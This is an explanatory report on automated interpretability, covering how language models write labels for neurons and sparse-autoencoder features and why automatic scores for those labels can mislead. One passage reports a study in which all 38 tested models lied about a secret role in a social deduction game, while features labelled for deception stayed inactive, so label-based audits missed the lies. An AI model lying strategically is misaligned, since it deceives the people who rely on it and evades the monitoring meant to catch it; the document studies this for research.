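# Checking machine-generated labels of neural network components

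## What a machine-generated label says about a component

Automated interpretability uses a language model to write short, plain-language descriptions of the inner parts of another neural network. For example, a part that becomes active on "Monday" and "Friday" might get the label "days of the week". Researchers automate the labelling because modern networks have far too many parts for people to examine one by one. They use the labels to find a concept inside a network, change how the network behaves, or audit it for dangerous behaviour. Some labels are wrong, and identifying them requires knowing what a label describes and how it was produced.

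### Neurons, activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or word fragments, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers updates that list until the model can predict the next token. Neurons are units inside the layers that do part of this updating. Each neuron outputs one number per token, called its activation, and researchers say the neuron fires when that number is clearly above zero. *NeuronScope* (2026), a method for labelling neurons, treats a neuron as a function from a text to a single number. GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, has 307,200 neurons, with 6,400 in each of its 48 layers.

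Many neurons are hard to label because they fire on several unrelated things instead of one recognisable thing. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. In *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) attribute this to a model's activations encoding more concepts than they have dimensions, so that concepts share neurons.

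The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. An SAE rewrites those activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large set. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper on Google's SAEs for its Gemma 3 models, write its two halves as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

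$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is the list of $n$ activations that the model produces at one layer for one token. The encoder (the upper line) multiplies $x$ by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset and applies $\sigma$, a function that sets negative results, and in some designs small positive ones, to zero. The result, $f(x)$, is a much longer list of $M$ numbers, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each of those numbers by its own column of $W_{dec}$, then adds the products and an offset $b_{dec}$ to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. Suppose that only entries 12 and 907 of $f(x)$ are non-zero, with values 3 and 0.5. Then $\hat{x} = 3d_{12} + 0.5d_{907} + b_{dec}$, where $d_i$ is column $i$ of $W_{dec}$.

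Training penalises both the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and the amount of activity in $f(x)$. Rai and colleagues point out that without the second penalty, the encoder could memorise its input, because $f(x)$ has more dimensions than $x$.

A feature is one of the $M$ directions, together with its activation on each token. This report uses "component" for both neurons and features. Some authors use "feature" for a human concept that the model encodes, and McDougall and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" to keep the two apart. The distinction matters for labels because training does not guarantee that a learned direction matches a concept people have a word for. Google DeepMind (2024) illustrated one feature by colouring the tokens on which it fires: "hot" in "hot cakes", "Croesus" in "rich like Croesus", and "nail" in "hit the nail on the head". The caption describes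 the feature as "apparently related to idioms", but qualifiers like "apparently" tend to be dropped when labels are stored in a database.

### How a label is made

Labelling at scale began at OpenAI, where Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, as reported in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and recorded each neuron's activation on each token. For each neuron, they picked the five excerpts with the highest single-token activation. They gave GPT-4 these excerpts as a column of tokens with their activations alongside, and GPT-4 returned a short description. GPT-4 also graded the descriptions and gave most of them poor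 grades.

A more recent pipeline is that of Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, who work with SAE features. It goes like this:

1. Run a large body of text, here 10 million tokens, through the model and its SAE, and note where each feature fires. A stretch of text on which a feature fires is an activating example. Some features yield few or none: in an SAE with 131,000 features, 15% never fired on this sample.
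2. For each feature, pick 40 activating examples of 32 tokens. Mark the tokens that fire and write their activations after the example. Lee and colleagues had introduced a similar format, with square brackets around the firing tokens.
3. Show the examples to the explainer, the language model that writes the label (here Llama 3.1 70B Instruct), and ask what they have in common.
4. Store the answer, usually a phrase or a sentence, as the feature's label.

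For one feature, the examples included "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and the explainer produced a sentence describing prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often a return or reversal. Labeling costs about $200 per million features.

The choice of examples in step 2 affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer given only the strongest examples tends to write concise, specific labels that don't cover the feature's weaker activity. When they sampled evenly across the full range of strengths, some labels became too broad to mean much. The format of the prompt also mattered, at least with weaker explainers. In Lee and colleagues' study, five of the researchers rated labels from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, replacing the column of numbers with plain text and a list of the firing tokens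 raised the average rating from 3.49 to 4.31. With GPT-4, the difference almost disappeared.

Many pipelines also give the explainer the tokens that a feature promotes, which are those that become more likely to come next when the feature is active. Researchers estimate these by multiplying the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into next-token scores. With a stepwise prompt from EleutherAI, a research group, the explainer lists interesting tokens, writes down what the examples share, lists the promoted tokens and only then writes the label. Neuronpedia, a public website of feature pages, preserves some of this working. For one feature, the explainer received Welsh and Gaelic word fragments as top tokens, promoted tokens such as "Gael" and "Ireland", and texts that included the motto of the Isle of Man. It settled on Celtic languages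 and cultures as the theme and then drafted several candidate phrases, only one of which appears in the stored label.

By 2026, researchers had developed alternatives to generating a label from a single prompt. In agentic methods, as *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes them, the explainer proposes a hypothesis, tests it and revises it over several rounds. *NeuronScope* divides the work among several model agents to separate the different things a polysemantic neuron fires on. Its labels predicted activations better than single-pass labels did in three open models. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) generates labels by putting a feature's internal representation into words. It cites SAEExplainer, another 2026 method, which tunes the explainer with feedback from activations.

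Researchers want to automate labeling because SAEs have so many features. Kim and colleagues report that an SAE typically has 16,384 to 262,144 features. The Gemma Scope 2 release includes SAEs for every layer of five models, and a few of these SAEs have about a million features. At one minute per feature, a person would need about 4,400 hours, or more than two working years, to inspect an SAE with 262,144 features. Kim and colleagues note that earlier studies typically inspected about a hundred features by hand.

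### Three claims in one phrase

A reader who sees "days of the week" beside a component can take it to mean that the component fires whenever a day of the week appears, or that it fires on nothing else. Someone who plans to intervene on the model will take it to mean that turning the component up makes the model write about days of the week. Any one of these claims can be true of a component when the others are false.

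Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, join the two claims about firing into one, that the neuron fires on "all and only" the matching inputs, and test the causal claim separately. For the claims about firing they use two fractions. Let $Q$ be a set of test inputs, $E$ the set of inputs that match the label, and $a(q)$ the component's activation on input $q$. Then

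$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\{q \in Q : q \in E,\ a(q) > 0\}|}{|\{q \in Q : q \in E\}|}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|\{q \in Q : q \in E,\ a(q) > 0\}|}{|\{q \in Q : a(q) > 0\}|}$$

Precision is the share of matching inputs that make the component fire. Recall is the share of firing inputs that match the label. An invented test of ten sentences shows the arithmetic:

| Sentence | Matches "days of the week"? | Fires? |
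|---|---|---|
| The choir meets every Wednesday. | yes | yes |
| Rent is due on Monday. | yes | yes |
| They fly home on Friday. | yes | yes |
| The museum is free on Sunday. | yes | yes |
| Thursday suits her best. | yes | no |
| He works every other Saturday. | yes | no |
| The festival opens in March. | no | yes |
| The soup needs more salt. | no | no |
| Her brother repairs bicycles. | no | no |
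| The bridge is two miles long. | no | no |

Six sentences match the label and the component fires on four of them, so precision is 4/6, or 0.67. The component fires on five sentences and four of those match, so recall is 4/5, or 0.80. The sentences about the soup, the bicycles and the bridge affect neither number. Both numbers depend heavily on which sentences the tester included. Without the sentences about Thursday and Saturday, precision would be 1. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a neuron with the same label, which fired in sentences about Wednesday and Philadelphia but not in one about Thursday.

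Calculating these fractions also assumes that people agree on what matches a label. For the label "years between 2000 and 2003", Huang and colleagues decide that "between" includes the end points, but note that this varies with context. They say that such labels often need explanations of their own. They also count the phrase "the year before 2002" as a match, though a stricter tester might accept only numerals.

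The causal claim needs different evidence, because most labelling pipelines use only the inputs that make a component fire. OpenAI's announcement of the 2023 work gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron could be raising the odds that the next word starts with a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences, and the label "full stops" fits both. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mostly on sentences about business competition and makes the model more likely to write "war", as in "trade war" or "bidding war". A full description of this feature has to cover both its inputs and its outputs. Some features are easier to describe by their outputs. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model write words related to reputation, but the inputs it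 fires on have no simple description. A pipeline that shows the explainer only activating examples can easily mislabel such features.

### Who relies on labels, and what a wrong one costs

The most common use of labels is search. Neuronpedia's "Search Explanations" function lets people find features by the words in their labels. A misleading label in the results wastes a few minutes if the user goes on to check the activating examples. Failing to find a relevant feature at all is more serious. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) applies label search to an image model, comparing a concept the user types in with the stored labels. A quality filter removed doubtful labels and left about 5,000 of the 7,690 live features with a label, so no search by label can find the remaining third or so.

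Steering means raising or lowering a component's activation while the model runs, to see how the output changes. People often choose which feature to steer by its label or by the text on which it fires, and so assume that the causal claim is true. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, show how this assumption can fail. They raised the activation of a feature that fires on the word "primary". At moderate strength this did nothing useful, and at high strength the model wrote "school school school", as if continuing from "primary". They then selected features by their effect on the output, raising each feature's activation on a neutral prompt and checking whether the tokens it should promote became more likely. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, this filter raised the score of SAE steering from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of a Gemma 2 model, and from 0.387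 to 0.470 at layer 31. The paper's headline gain of two to three times is nearer to a comparison with the lower SAE scores published in AxBench. Choosing the wrong kind of feature can thus make steering much less effective, and can make SAEs look worse at steering than they are.

Labels also appear in circuit diagrams. A circuit is a path of connected components that carries out some behaviour, and researchers draw it as a graph with a label on each node. Readers follow the labels in sequence to understand how the circuit works, so one wrong label can mislead them about the whole path. If each label had an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, all five labels on a five-node path would be right only about a third of the time.

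Accurate labels matter most in safety audits. Google DeepMind (2025) hopes that researchers will use its Gemma features to audit and debug AI agents, and an auditor might watch every feature with "deception" in its label. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried something similar in *The Secret Agenda*. They put 38 models into a social deduction game in which lying about a secret role was the best way to win, and every model lied at least once. They inspected features in a Gemma model and found that those with labels such as "deception and betrayal" were mostly inactive during the lies. Turning deception-related features up or down in a Llama model did not stop it from lying, although turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

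The paper describes these findings as preliminary, and some models played only two games. It suggests that the labels may be inaccurate, or that no single feature carries strategic lying. The findings also fit a more mundane explanation, that a feature can fire reliably on text about betrayal without playing any part in the model's own lying. In that case, the label correctly described what makes the feature fire, and the mistake was to read it as a claim about what the feature causes. An auditor who made this mistake would see that the features were inactive and conclude that the model was honest.

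### What counts as verification

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* admits that the company lacks good ways to check whether interpretations are valid. Researchers commonly use a score from another language model instead. Kim and colleagues object that this is circular, because language models both write and grade the labels, with no ground truth to reveal errors that the labeling and grading models share.

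In a verification workflow, a person sees evidence independent of the label and can confirm, revise or reject the label. Independent evidence comes from the component's own behaviour, such as its activations on particular inputs or the change in the model's output under steering. A web page that shows only the label and its score is not a verification workflow, and neither is one that shows activating examples but gives the reader no way to correct the label. The examples that the explainer saw are real behaviour of the component, but they are less independent because the explainer fitted the label to them, so a match there is weak support. Inputs that the explainer never saw are a stronger test, especially close negatives, which resemble the activating examples but do not activate the component.

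## How labels are scored without a person

A language model scores most labels, and no person checks them. Researchers store each score with its label in a database or average the scores to compare explainers or SAE designs. Nearly all these scores are based on the idea that a good label should let someone who has never seen the component predict when it fires. The scorer uses the label to make these predictions for some text, and a program compares them with the recorded activations.

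### Simulation

The OpenAI team that labelled GPT-2 XL in 2023 graded its labels by simulation. The scorer takes the label and a passage and predicts each token's activation on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual activations, pooled over all tokens in all the test passages:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

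Here $a_i$ is the actual activation on token $i$, $\hat{a}_i$ is the predicted one, and the bars denote averages. Perfect predictions give 1, and guesses unrelated to the component give about 0. For example, the five tokens "Meet me on Friday then" might have actual activations 0, 0, 0, 8, 0. A scorer with the label "days of the week" might predict 0, 0, 0, 9, 3, which gives a correlation of 0.94. Doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged, because it does not depend on their scale.

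Simulation takes a lot of compute because it requires a predicted activation for every token. Researchers therefore tend to run it on a small "top-and-random" set, which mixes the passages that activate the component most with random ones. Paulo and colleagues note that this oversampling biases the score. They also question the simulation task itself, because an SAE feature is zero on almost every token, so a label's accuracy depends mostly on whether it predicts when the feature fires. They propose scores that test only this and take less compute.

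### Detection, fuzzing and embedding similarity

In detection, the scorer gets the label and a set of whole passages, some of which make the component fire, and picks out the ones that do. Paulo and colleagues used 100 firing and 100 non-firing passages per feature when they compared ways of writing labels, with ten firing passages from each tenth of the activation range. A common way to grade the answers is balanced accuracy:

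$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of firing passages accepted} + \text{share of non-firing passages rejected})$$

A scorer that accepts everything gets 0.5, and so does one that flips a coin.

Fuzzing applies the same test to single tokens. Each passage has some tokens marked. In some passages the component fires on the marked tokens, and in the others it doesn't. The scorer decides which passages have correct marks, and chance is again 0.5.

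Disagreement between the two scores can be informative. Suppose a component fires on "that" only after verbs of saying, and its label is "the word 'that'". The label does well on fuzzing, because correct marks are always on "that" and wrong ones rarely are. It does worse on detection, because many passages where the component doesn't fire also contain the word.

Embedding similarity needs no yes-or-no answers. An embedding model converts the label and each passage into lists of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and a program ranks the passages by their similarity to the label. The score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen firing passage ranks above a randomly chosen non-firing one:

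$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the firing passage ranks higher}}{\text{all pairs of one firing and one non-firing passage}}$$

If two firing passages have similarities of 0.8 and 0.5, and two non-firing ones have 0.6 and 0.2, the firing passage has the higher similarity in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average. Some researchers also report detection and fuzzing results as an AUROC, using the scorer's confidence to rank the items.

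### Intervention scoring

All the scores so far concern what makes a component fire. Intervention scoring tests the causal claim. The model under study continues a set of prompts twice, once normally and once under steering. The scorer then estimates how probable the label is as a description of each text. With $z$ for the label, $x$ for a prompt, $g$ for a normal continuation and $i$ for a continuation under intervention, the score is

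$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\log p(z \mid i) - \mathbb{E}_{g}\log p(z \mid g)\,\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. If the label's probability rises from 1 in 1,000 after normal text to 1 in 100 after changed text, that prompt contributes $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. A label with no bearing on the effect scores about 0. A strong enough intervention can force the model into repeating itself, which is easy to describe and means little, so Paulo and colleagues compare scores only between interventions that shift the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount.

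In a test of intervention scoring on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, real labels scored higher than randomly assigned ones. Features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. The reputation feature, which is easier to describe by its output, has a detection score of only 0.6.

The table gives Paulo and colleagues' estimates of the cost of simulation, detection and fuzzing, with 100 passages per feature and Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer. The higher price for simulation is for predicting one token at a time, and the lower price is for a method that needs probabilities that the companies behind closed models do not provide.

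| Score | What the scorer judges | Measure | Chance | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | activation of every token | correlation | 0 | $3,600 or $18,700 |
| Detection | whether a passage makes the component fire | balanced accuracy or AUROC | 0.5 | $588 |
| Fuzzing | whether the marks are in the right place | balanced accuracy or AUROC | 0.5 | $676 |
| Embedding | similarity of label and passage | AUROC | 0.5 | $50 |
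| Intervention | fit between label and changed output | change in log-probability | 0 | – |

### Balanced tests and rare features

A label with a detection score above 90% may still be unreliable in ordinary text, because the component fires on half of the test passages but on almost no passages of ordinary text.

Suppose that a component fires on 0.5% of passages. A scorer with its label accepts 90% of the firing passages and wrongly accepts 5% of the others. On a balanced test it gets (90% + 95%) / 2 = 92.5%. On 100,000 ordinary passages it does this:

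| | Component fires | Component silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |
| Scorer accepts | 450 | 4,975 | 5,425 |

Only 450 of the 5,425 accepted passages, or about 8%, really make the component fire. If the accepted passages are the ones that match the label, recall is 0.90 and precision is 0.08. An auditor who took the label at face value would expect the component to fire on all 5,425 passages and would find it silent on eleven out of twelve. In general, with $t$ for the share of firing passages accepted, $f$ for the share of others accepted and $p$ for how often the component fires,

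$$\text{precision} = \frac{t\,p}{t\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Real SAE features can be much rarer than this. Paulo and colleagues put the passages where a feature fires at under 0.01% of the relevant text. At that rate, the same scorer's precision would be below 0.2%.

Even if a scorer makes no mistakes on 100 non-firing passages, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, and then only 13% of the passages it accepts in the example would fire. Measuring precision directly takes a lot of text. If a feature fires on 0.5% of passages, collecting 50 firing passages by random sampling requires about 10,000 passages, which would raise the cost of detection from $588 to about $59,000 per 100,000 features.

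Labels that are too broad also score well, for the same reason. If a label covers every firing passage and an equal number of silent ones, it matches 1% of text instead of 0.5%. Its precision is 0.5, but a scorer that applied it perfectly would get a balanced accuracy of 99.7%. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) studies this kind of failure systematically. Its simplest example is a neuron that fires on pictures of pets, tested on two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", and precision is perfect for both "pet" and "dog". Intersection over union, the number of inputs that both match and fire divided by the number that do either, is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

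They then ran two checks on 18 evaluation measures. One check deletes half of the inputs that count as matching, to mimic a label that is too narrow. The other adds extra matches, to mimic a label that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Correlation, cosine similarity, F1 (which combines precision and recall), intersection over union and the area under the precision-recall curve passed. AUROC, recall alone and correlation computed on top-and-random samples failed. Passing is a minimum requirement, and the most widely used scores for SAE labels rely on measures or samples that don't meet it.

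### High scores from random networks

Researchers also use average scores as evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. One way to test that inference is to run the whole pipeline on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did so in a paper that appeared at the 2026 ICLR conference. They worked with Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each model:

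- the ordinary trained model
- "step 0", the same model before any training
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- a model randomised in the same way except for its embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens at the input and output
- a control, in which the trained model receives a fresh random vector every time a token occurs, so that no word has a stable representation

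Llama 3.1 70B wrote and graded labels for 100 features sampled from each SAE, and the results were mainly reported as fuzzing AUROC. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlap, while the control stays near chance (0.5). Among the individual features published, four from the control scored between 0.46 and 0.57, and sixteen from the trained model scored between 0.63 and 0.99. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one, which fits an earlier finding that scores could be used to distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers.

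A random network can produce features with high scores because it still treats the same word in much the same way each time. One feature from a randomised model fired on the word "small" in passages about small dogs and small clothing sizes, and its label was about adjectives of size. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained model but stayed low in the randomised models, so the randomised models' features were mostly about one or a few tokens. Only the trained model had features that fired on many different tokens and still had high-scoring labels, a difference that was not visible in the average score.

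In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the SAE instead. They trained SAEs on a real model, Gemma 2 2B, but froze the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let the decoder directions move only slightly from where they started. These restricted SAEs averaged 0.87 on automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, although the comparison came from a single run.

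Together, the two studies show that a high-scoring label does not establish that a feature is part of a meaningful computation. They do not show that the labels are wrong, since a label about "small" is correct for a feature that fires on "small" even if the network was never trained. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models beyond what they find in random ones.

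High scores do not guarantee a good fit either. One of their own features from the trained model has a fuzzing score of 0.957 for a label that describes numbers used as identifiers or reference values in formal documents, academic papers and technical texts. The published activating examples are mostly street addresses in Austria, Switzerland, Italy and Germany. "House numbers in European addresses" looks like a much better label, but the fuzzing test gave it little advantage.

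### Getting the answers without the label

A score is evidence about a label only if the scorer needed the label to get that score. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested whether the label was needed by writing simple rules that use only the layout of the test, not the label or the text.

The clearest case comes from fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for features of GPT-2 small. A typical run has twenty firing passages, each 17 tokens long, and five non-firing ones. The pipeline cuts the firing passages around the strongest activation, so the peak falls on the middle token 91.3% of the time. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked therefore gets nearly everything right. Counting marks also works, because non-firing passages have 3.6 marks on average and firing ones only 1.9. OpenAI's simulation data have a different flaw. The files list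 each neuron's five most activating passages first, so a rule can predict activity on those five and none on the rest.

| Test data | Rule | Rule's score | Language model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, 500 GPT-2 small features | middle token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, 500 GPT-2 small features | number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, 12 Gemma 2 2B features | number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
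| Simulation, 400 GPT-2 XL neurons | passage is among the first five | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The first three rows are balanced accuracies and the last is a correlation. Neuronpedia does not store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the pipeline's code. If the marks in non-firing passages had been placed at random, the middle-token rule would have scored 0.880, still higher than the language models' scores. The counting rule does not depend on where the marks were.

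Chen found another leak in delphi, the code that Paulo and colleagues released. For every feature Chen examined, the explainer had already received 10 of the 50 test examples.

None of this proves that language models exploit the shortcuts. GPT-4 never saw the order of OpenAI's passages. The middle-token rule rejects a genuine firing passage in only eleven fuzzing items, and the scorers accepted nine or ten of those passages. Chen checked whether the flawed passages change which features score best, by scoring 49 features on Neuronpedia's passages and again on cleaner ones. The rankings largely agreed (a rank correlation of 0.73), and a test planned in advance did not show that the layout had reordered them. The test used only one scorer and one SAE, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

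For the cleaner passages, Chen cut 64-token windows from ordinary web text at random positions, so that the peak could fall anywhere in the window. The best rule based on position scored 0.015 in simulation. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, scored 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled between features. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with the shuffled ones. The labels therefore carry information that a scorer can use. Jev had scored 0.478 on the original passages for the same features, but those passages were also shorter and had a different mix of firing and non-firing text, so the shortcut may not explain the whole drop. Chen designed a similar fix for fuzzing but did not build it.

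The shuffled labels are worth copying because scoring them takes no more work than an ordinary scoring run and shows how much of a score is due to the label. Chen also recommends reporting the best label-free rule beside every score.

### How stable a score is

The next problem is whether a feature would get a similar score if someone ran the test again. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied the source of the text, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer and the wording of the label, and watched what happened to the scores of the same features. They summarised stability with the intraclass correlation:

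$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between features}}{\text{variance between features} + \text{variance within a feature}}$$

An ICC near 1 means that features keep their scores from one run to the next, and values under 0.5 count as poor. Detection scores changed little when the label was reworded, with an ICC of 0.82 for features of a small Pythia model and 0.93 for Apertus, a larger open model. Drawing new examples lowered the ICC to 0.18 and 0.07. Simulation was worse, with slightly negative values. A low ICC can also arise when the features in a sample are all about equally easy to label, so these figures alone don't show that every score is noise. But the rankings were also unstable. The ten best features by detection or simulation on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict, or less. By chance, two such lists from a pool of roughly 250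 features would share fewer than one feature on average.

Averages were much more stable. Mean detection on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text, including Wikipedia and computer code. Papers usually report averages, so the instability is easy to overlook. Using averages to compare SAE designs is still risky, because the choices van der Ben and colleagues varied accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE design did. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation, and the design for less than 7%.

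They judged detection the most stable score and fuzzing unreliable throughout, because even rewording the label changed its fuzzing score. Paulo and colleagues had found that fuzzing matched human ratings most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection and 0.32 for embedding similarity. Their raters judged each of 81 labels on several passages, using a scale from "not related to the text" to "describes the activation of the tokens". This wording suggests that raters mostly saw passages on which the feature fires. If so, the ratings mainly measured recall, and agreement with them is weak evidence that fuzzing identifies labels that are too broad.

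### Language models on both sides

Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B both to write labels and to grade them. OpenAI had earlier used GPT-4 for both tasks, and van der Ben and colleagues used Gemini Flash for both in most of their experiments. Kim and colleagues object that grading is circular when the same model does both, and they are partly right.

The scorer's predictions are compared with the component's actual activations, which don't depend on whether two language models agree. If a component fires on full stops and its label is "days of the week", a scorer that follows the label will make bad predictions, even if the same model wrote the label.

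The explainer and the scorer may both understand a label's words differently from how a person would. For example, an explainer might describe the feature for European house numbers as "reference values in formal documents", and a scorer with the same habits might interpret the phrase just as broadly. The label would then score high, even though a person reading it would think of footnotes and part numbers. The score measures how well the label conveys a meaning from one language model to another, and people may not take the same meaning from it. The two models can also overlook the same distinction. If neither separates house numbers from other numbers, and the test contains no close negatives, the omission won't lower the score.

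One precaution is to score labels with a different model from the one that wrote them. Paulo and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave similar distributions of detection and fuzzing scores to the same labels. This makes it less likely that a quirk of one model explains the results, but language models are trained on much the same text and may share many biases. Labels that people wrote carefully sometimes score below automatic ones, which is consistent with scorers favouring the phrasing of other models.

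Paulo and colleagues suggest using scores as feedback for training explainers, which would increase this risk. An explainer trained that way could learn to produce wordings that suit the scorer, or labels broad enough to pass a test with random non-firing passages. Its scores would then rise without its labels becoming more useful to a reader.

### What scores are good for

Automatic scores are still worth keeping. At Paulo and colleagues' prices, detection costs about $1,500 for an SAE with 262,144 features, or roughly half a cent per label. Anyone can also rerun the same test on the same passages to evaluate a new explainer or prompt, which is hard to do with a panel of people. Van der Ben and colleagues, who documented the instability, still conclude that the field should keep automatic scoring but use it more carefully. They suggest repeating the test on several random draws and reporting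 how much the scores vary.

Low scores are the most useful. A label can score high even if it is too broad, the layout of the test helped, or the feature doesn't matter to the model. A score near chance is stronger evidence that the label is bad, because a label that fits should help a competent scorer at least a little. Paulo and colleagues therefore propose a first pass that takes little compute, using embedding similarity to find the clearly bad labels so that an explainer can try again on those.

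A first pass that uses only inputs would also discard output-centric features, which should go to intervention scoring before anyone rejects them. Labels that pass are candidates for a person to examine, though some experts ignore the scores when choosing what to examine.

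## How labels go wrong

A label can fail because the explainer was given unrepresentative examples, because it described representative ones incorrectly, or because the component has no simple description. Knowing these causes helps a person check a label, since each one shows up differently in the component's activations.

### How often labels fail

In autumn 2025, Parkhamchuk and Payne audited the first 50 features of an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, as part of SPAR, an AI safety research programme. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written the labels using Paulo and colleagues' delphi code. A label passed if it covered most of the feature's activations, was at most two brief sentences long, held up in edge cases, had clear boundaries and mentioned any clear effect the feature had on the model's output. Nineteen of the 50 labels (38%) failed.

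| Failure | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | a long list of tokens that left out a paragraph-break pattern |
| Output-centric feature described by its inputs | 7 | an input pattern for a feature that anticipates words about applications |
| False | 2 | "short substrings" for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or long-winded | 3 | 89 words listing weekdays and time ranges, for a feature about times in formal event announcements |

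With only 50 features, the true rate for this SAE could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 52%. The rate also depends on what the reader needs from a label. A reader who only needs to know when a feature fires might reject just the nine labels (18%) that were false or had the wrong scope, while one who plans to steer the model would also reject the seven that missed an effect on the output.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) report a higher figure in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained language models to describe the features of Llama 3.1 8B, using Neuronpedia's labels as the correct answers. Another model graded each new description from 0 to 1 by its similarity to the Neuronpedia label. The researchers examined 100 descriptions that scored zero and attributed 43.5% of them to poor reference labels, though they do not explain how 100 cases can produce half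 a percentage point. They attributed about 27% to the trained model, 18% to very rare features and 11% to the grader. In one case, the reference label was about computational and algorithmic terms, but the feature fired on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". The trained model had correctly described comparisons and contrasts.

The 43.5% comes only from descriptions that disagreed completely with the reference label, so it is not the share of all Neuronpedia labels that are wrong. Wrong labels are overrepresented in that group because a good description of a badly labelled feature gets a zero. The trained models' average grade was about 0.76, so at most 24% of descriptions can have received a zero. Even at that maximum, the poor labels found this way would make up about 10% of all the labels tested. Other poor labels may have gone unnoticed, because a model trained on flawed labels can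 repeat their mistakes and get full marks.

### Only the strongest examples

Many pipelines show the explainer only the passages on which a component fires most strongly. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's data, weaker activations made up more than 98% of the total. The strongest examples often suggested a single clear pattern, while the weaker ones were much noisier. A label written from the strongest examples can therefore fit those examples well but describe most of the feature's activity badly.

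Some labels fit the first few examples in the list but fit later ones less and less well. If the page shows only the top examples, a person checking the label will not see the poor fit.

Strong examples can also hide a condition that the component depends on. One feature in the study fired on "video" in passages about recorded evidence. The label "video" would seem to fit those passages, but the feature did not fire on sentences about music videos.

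### Too broad or too narrow

If a label is too broad, a person can write sentences that match it and see no activation. If it is too narrow, the component also activates on passages that the label does not cover.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues measured both errors in the labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that matched each label and put each one in a sentence. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text on which each neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the text matched the label. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

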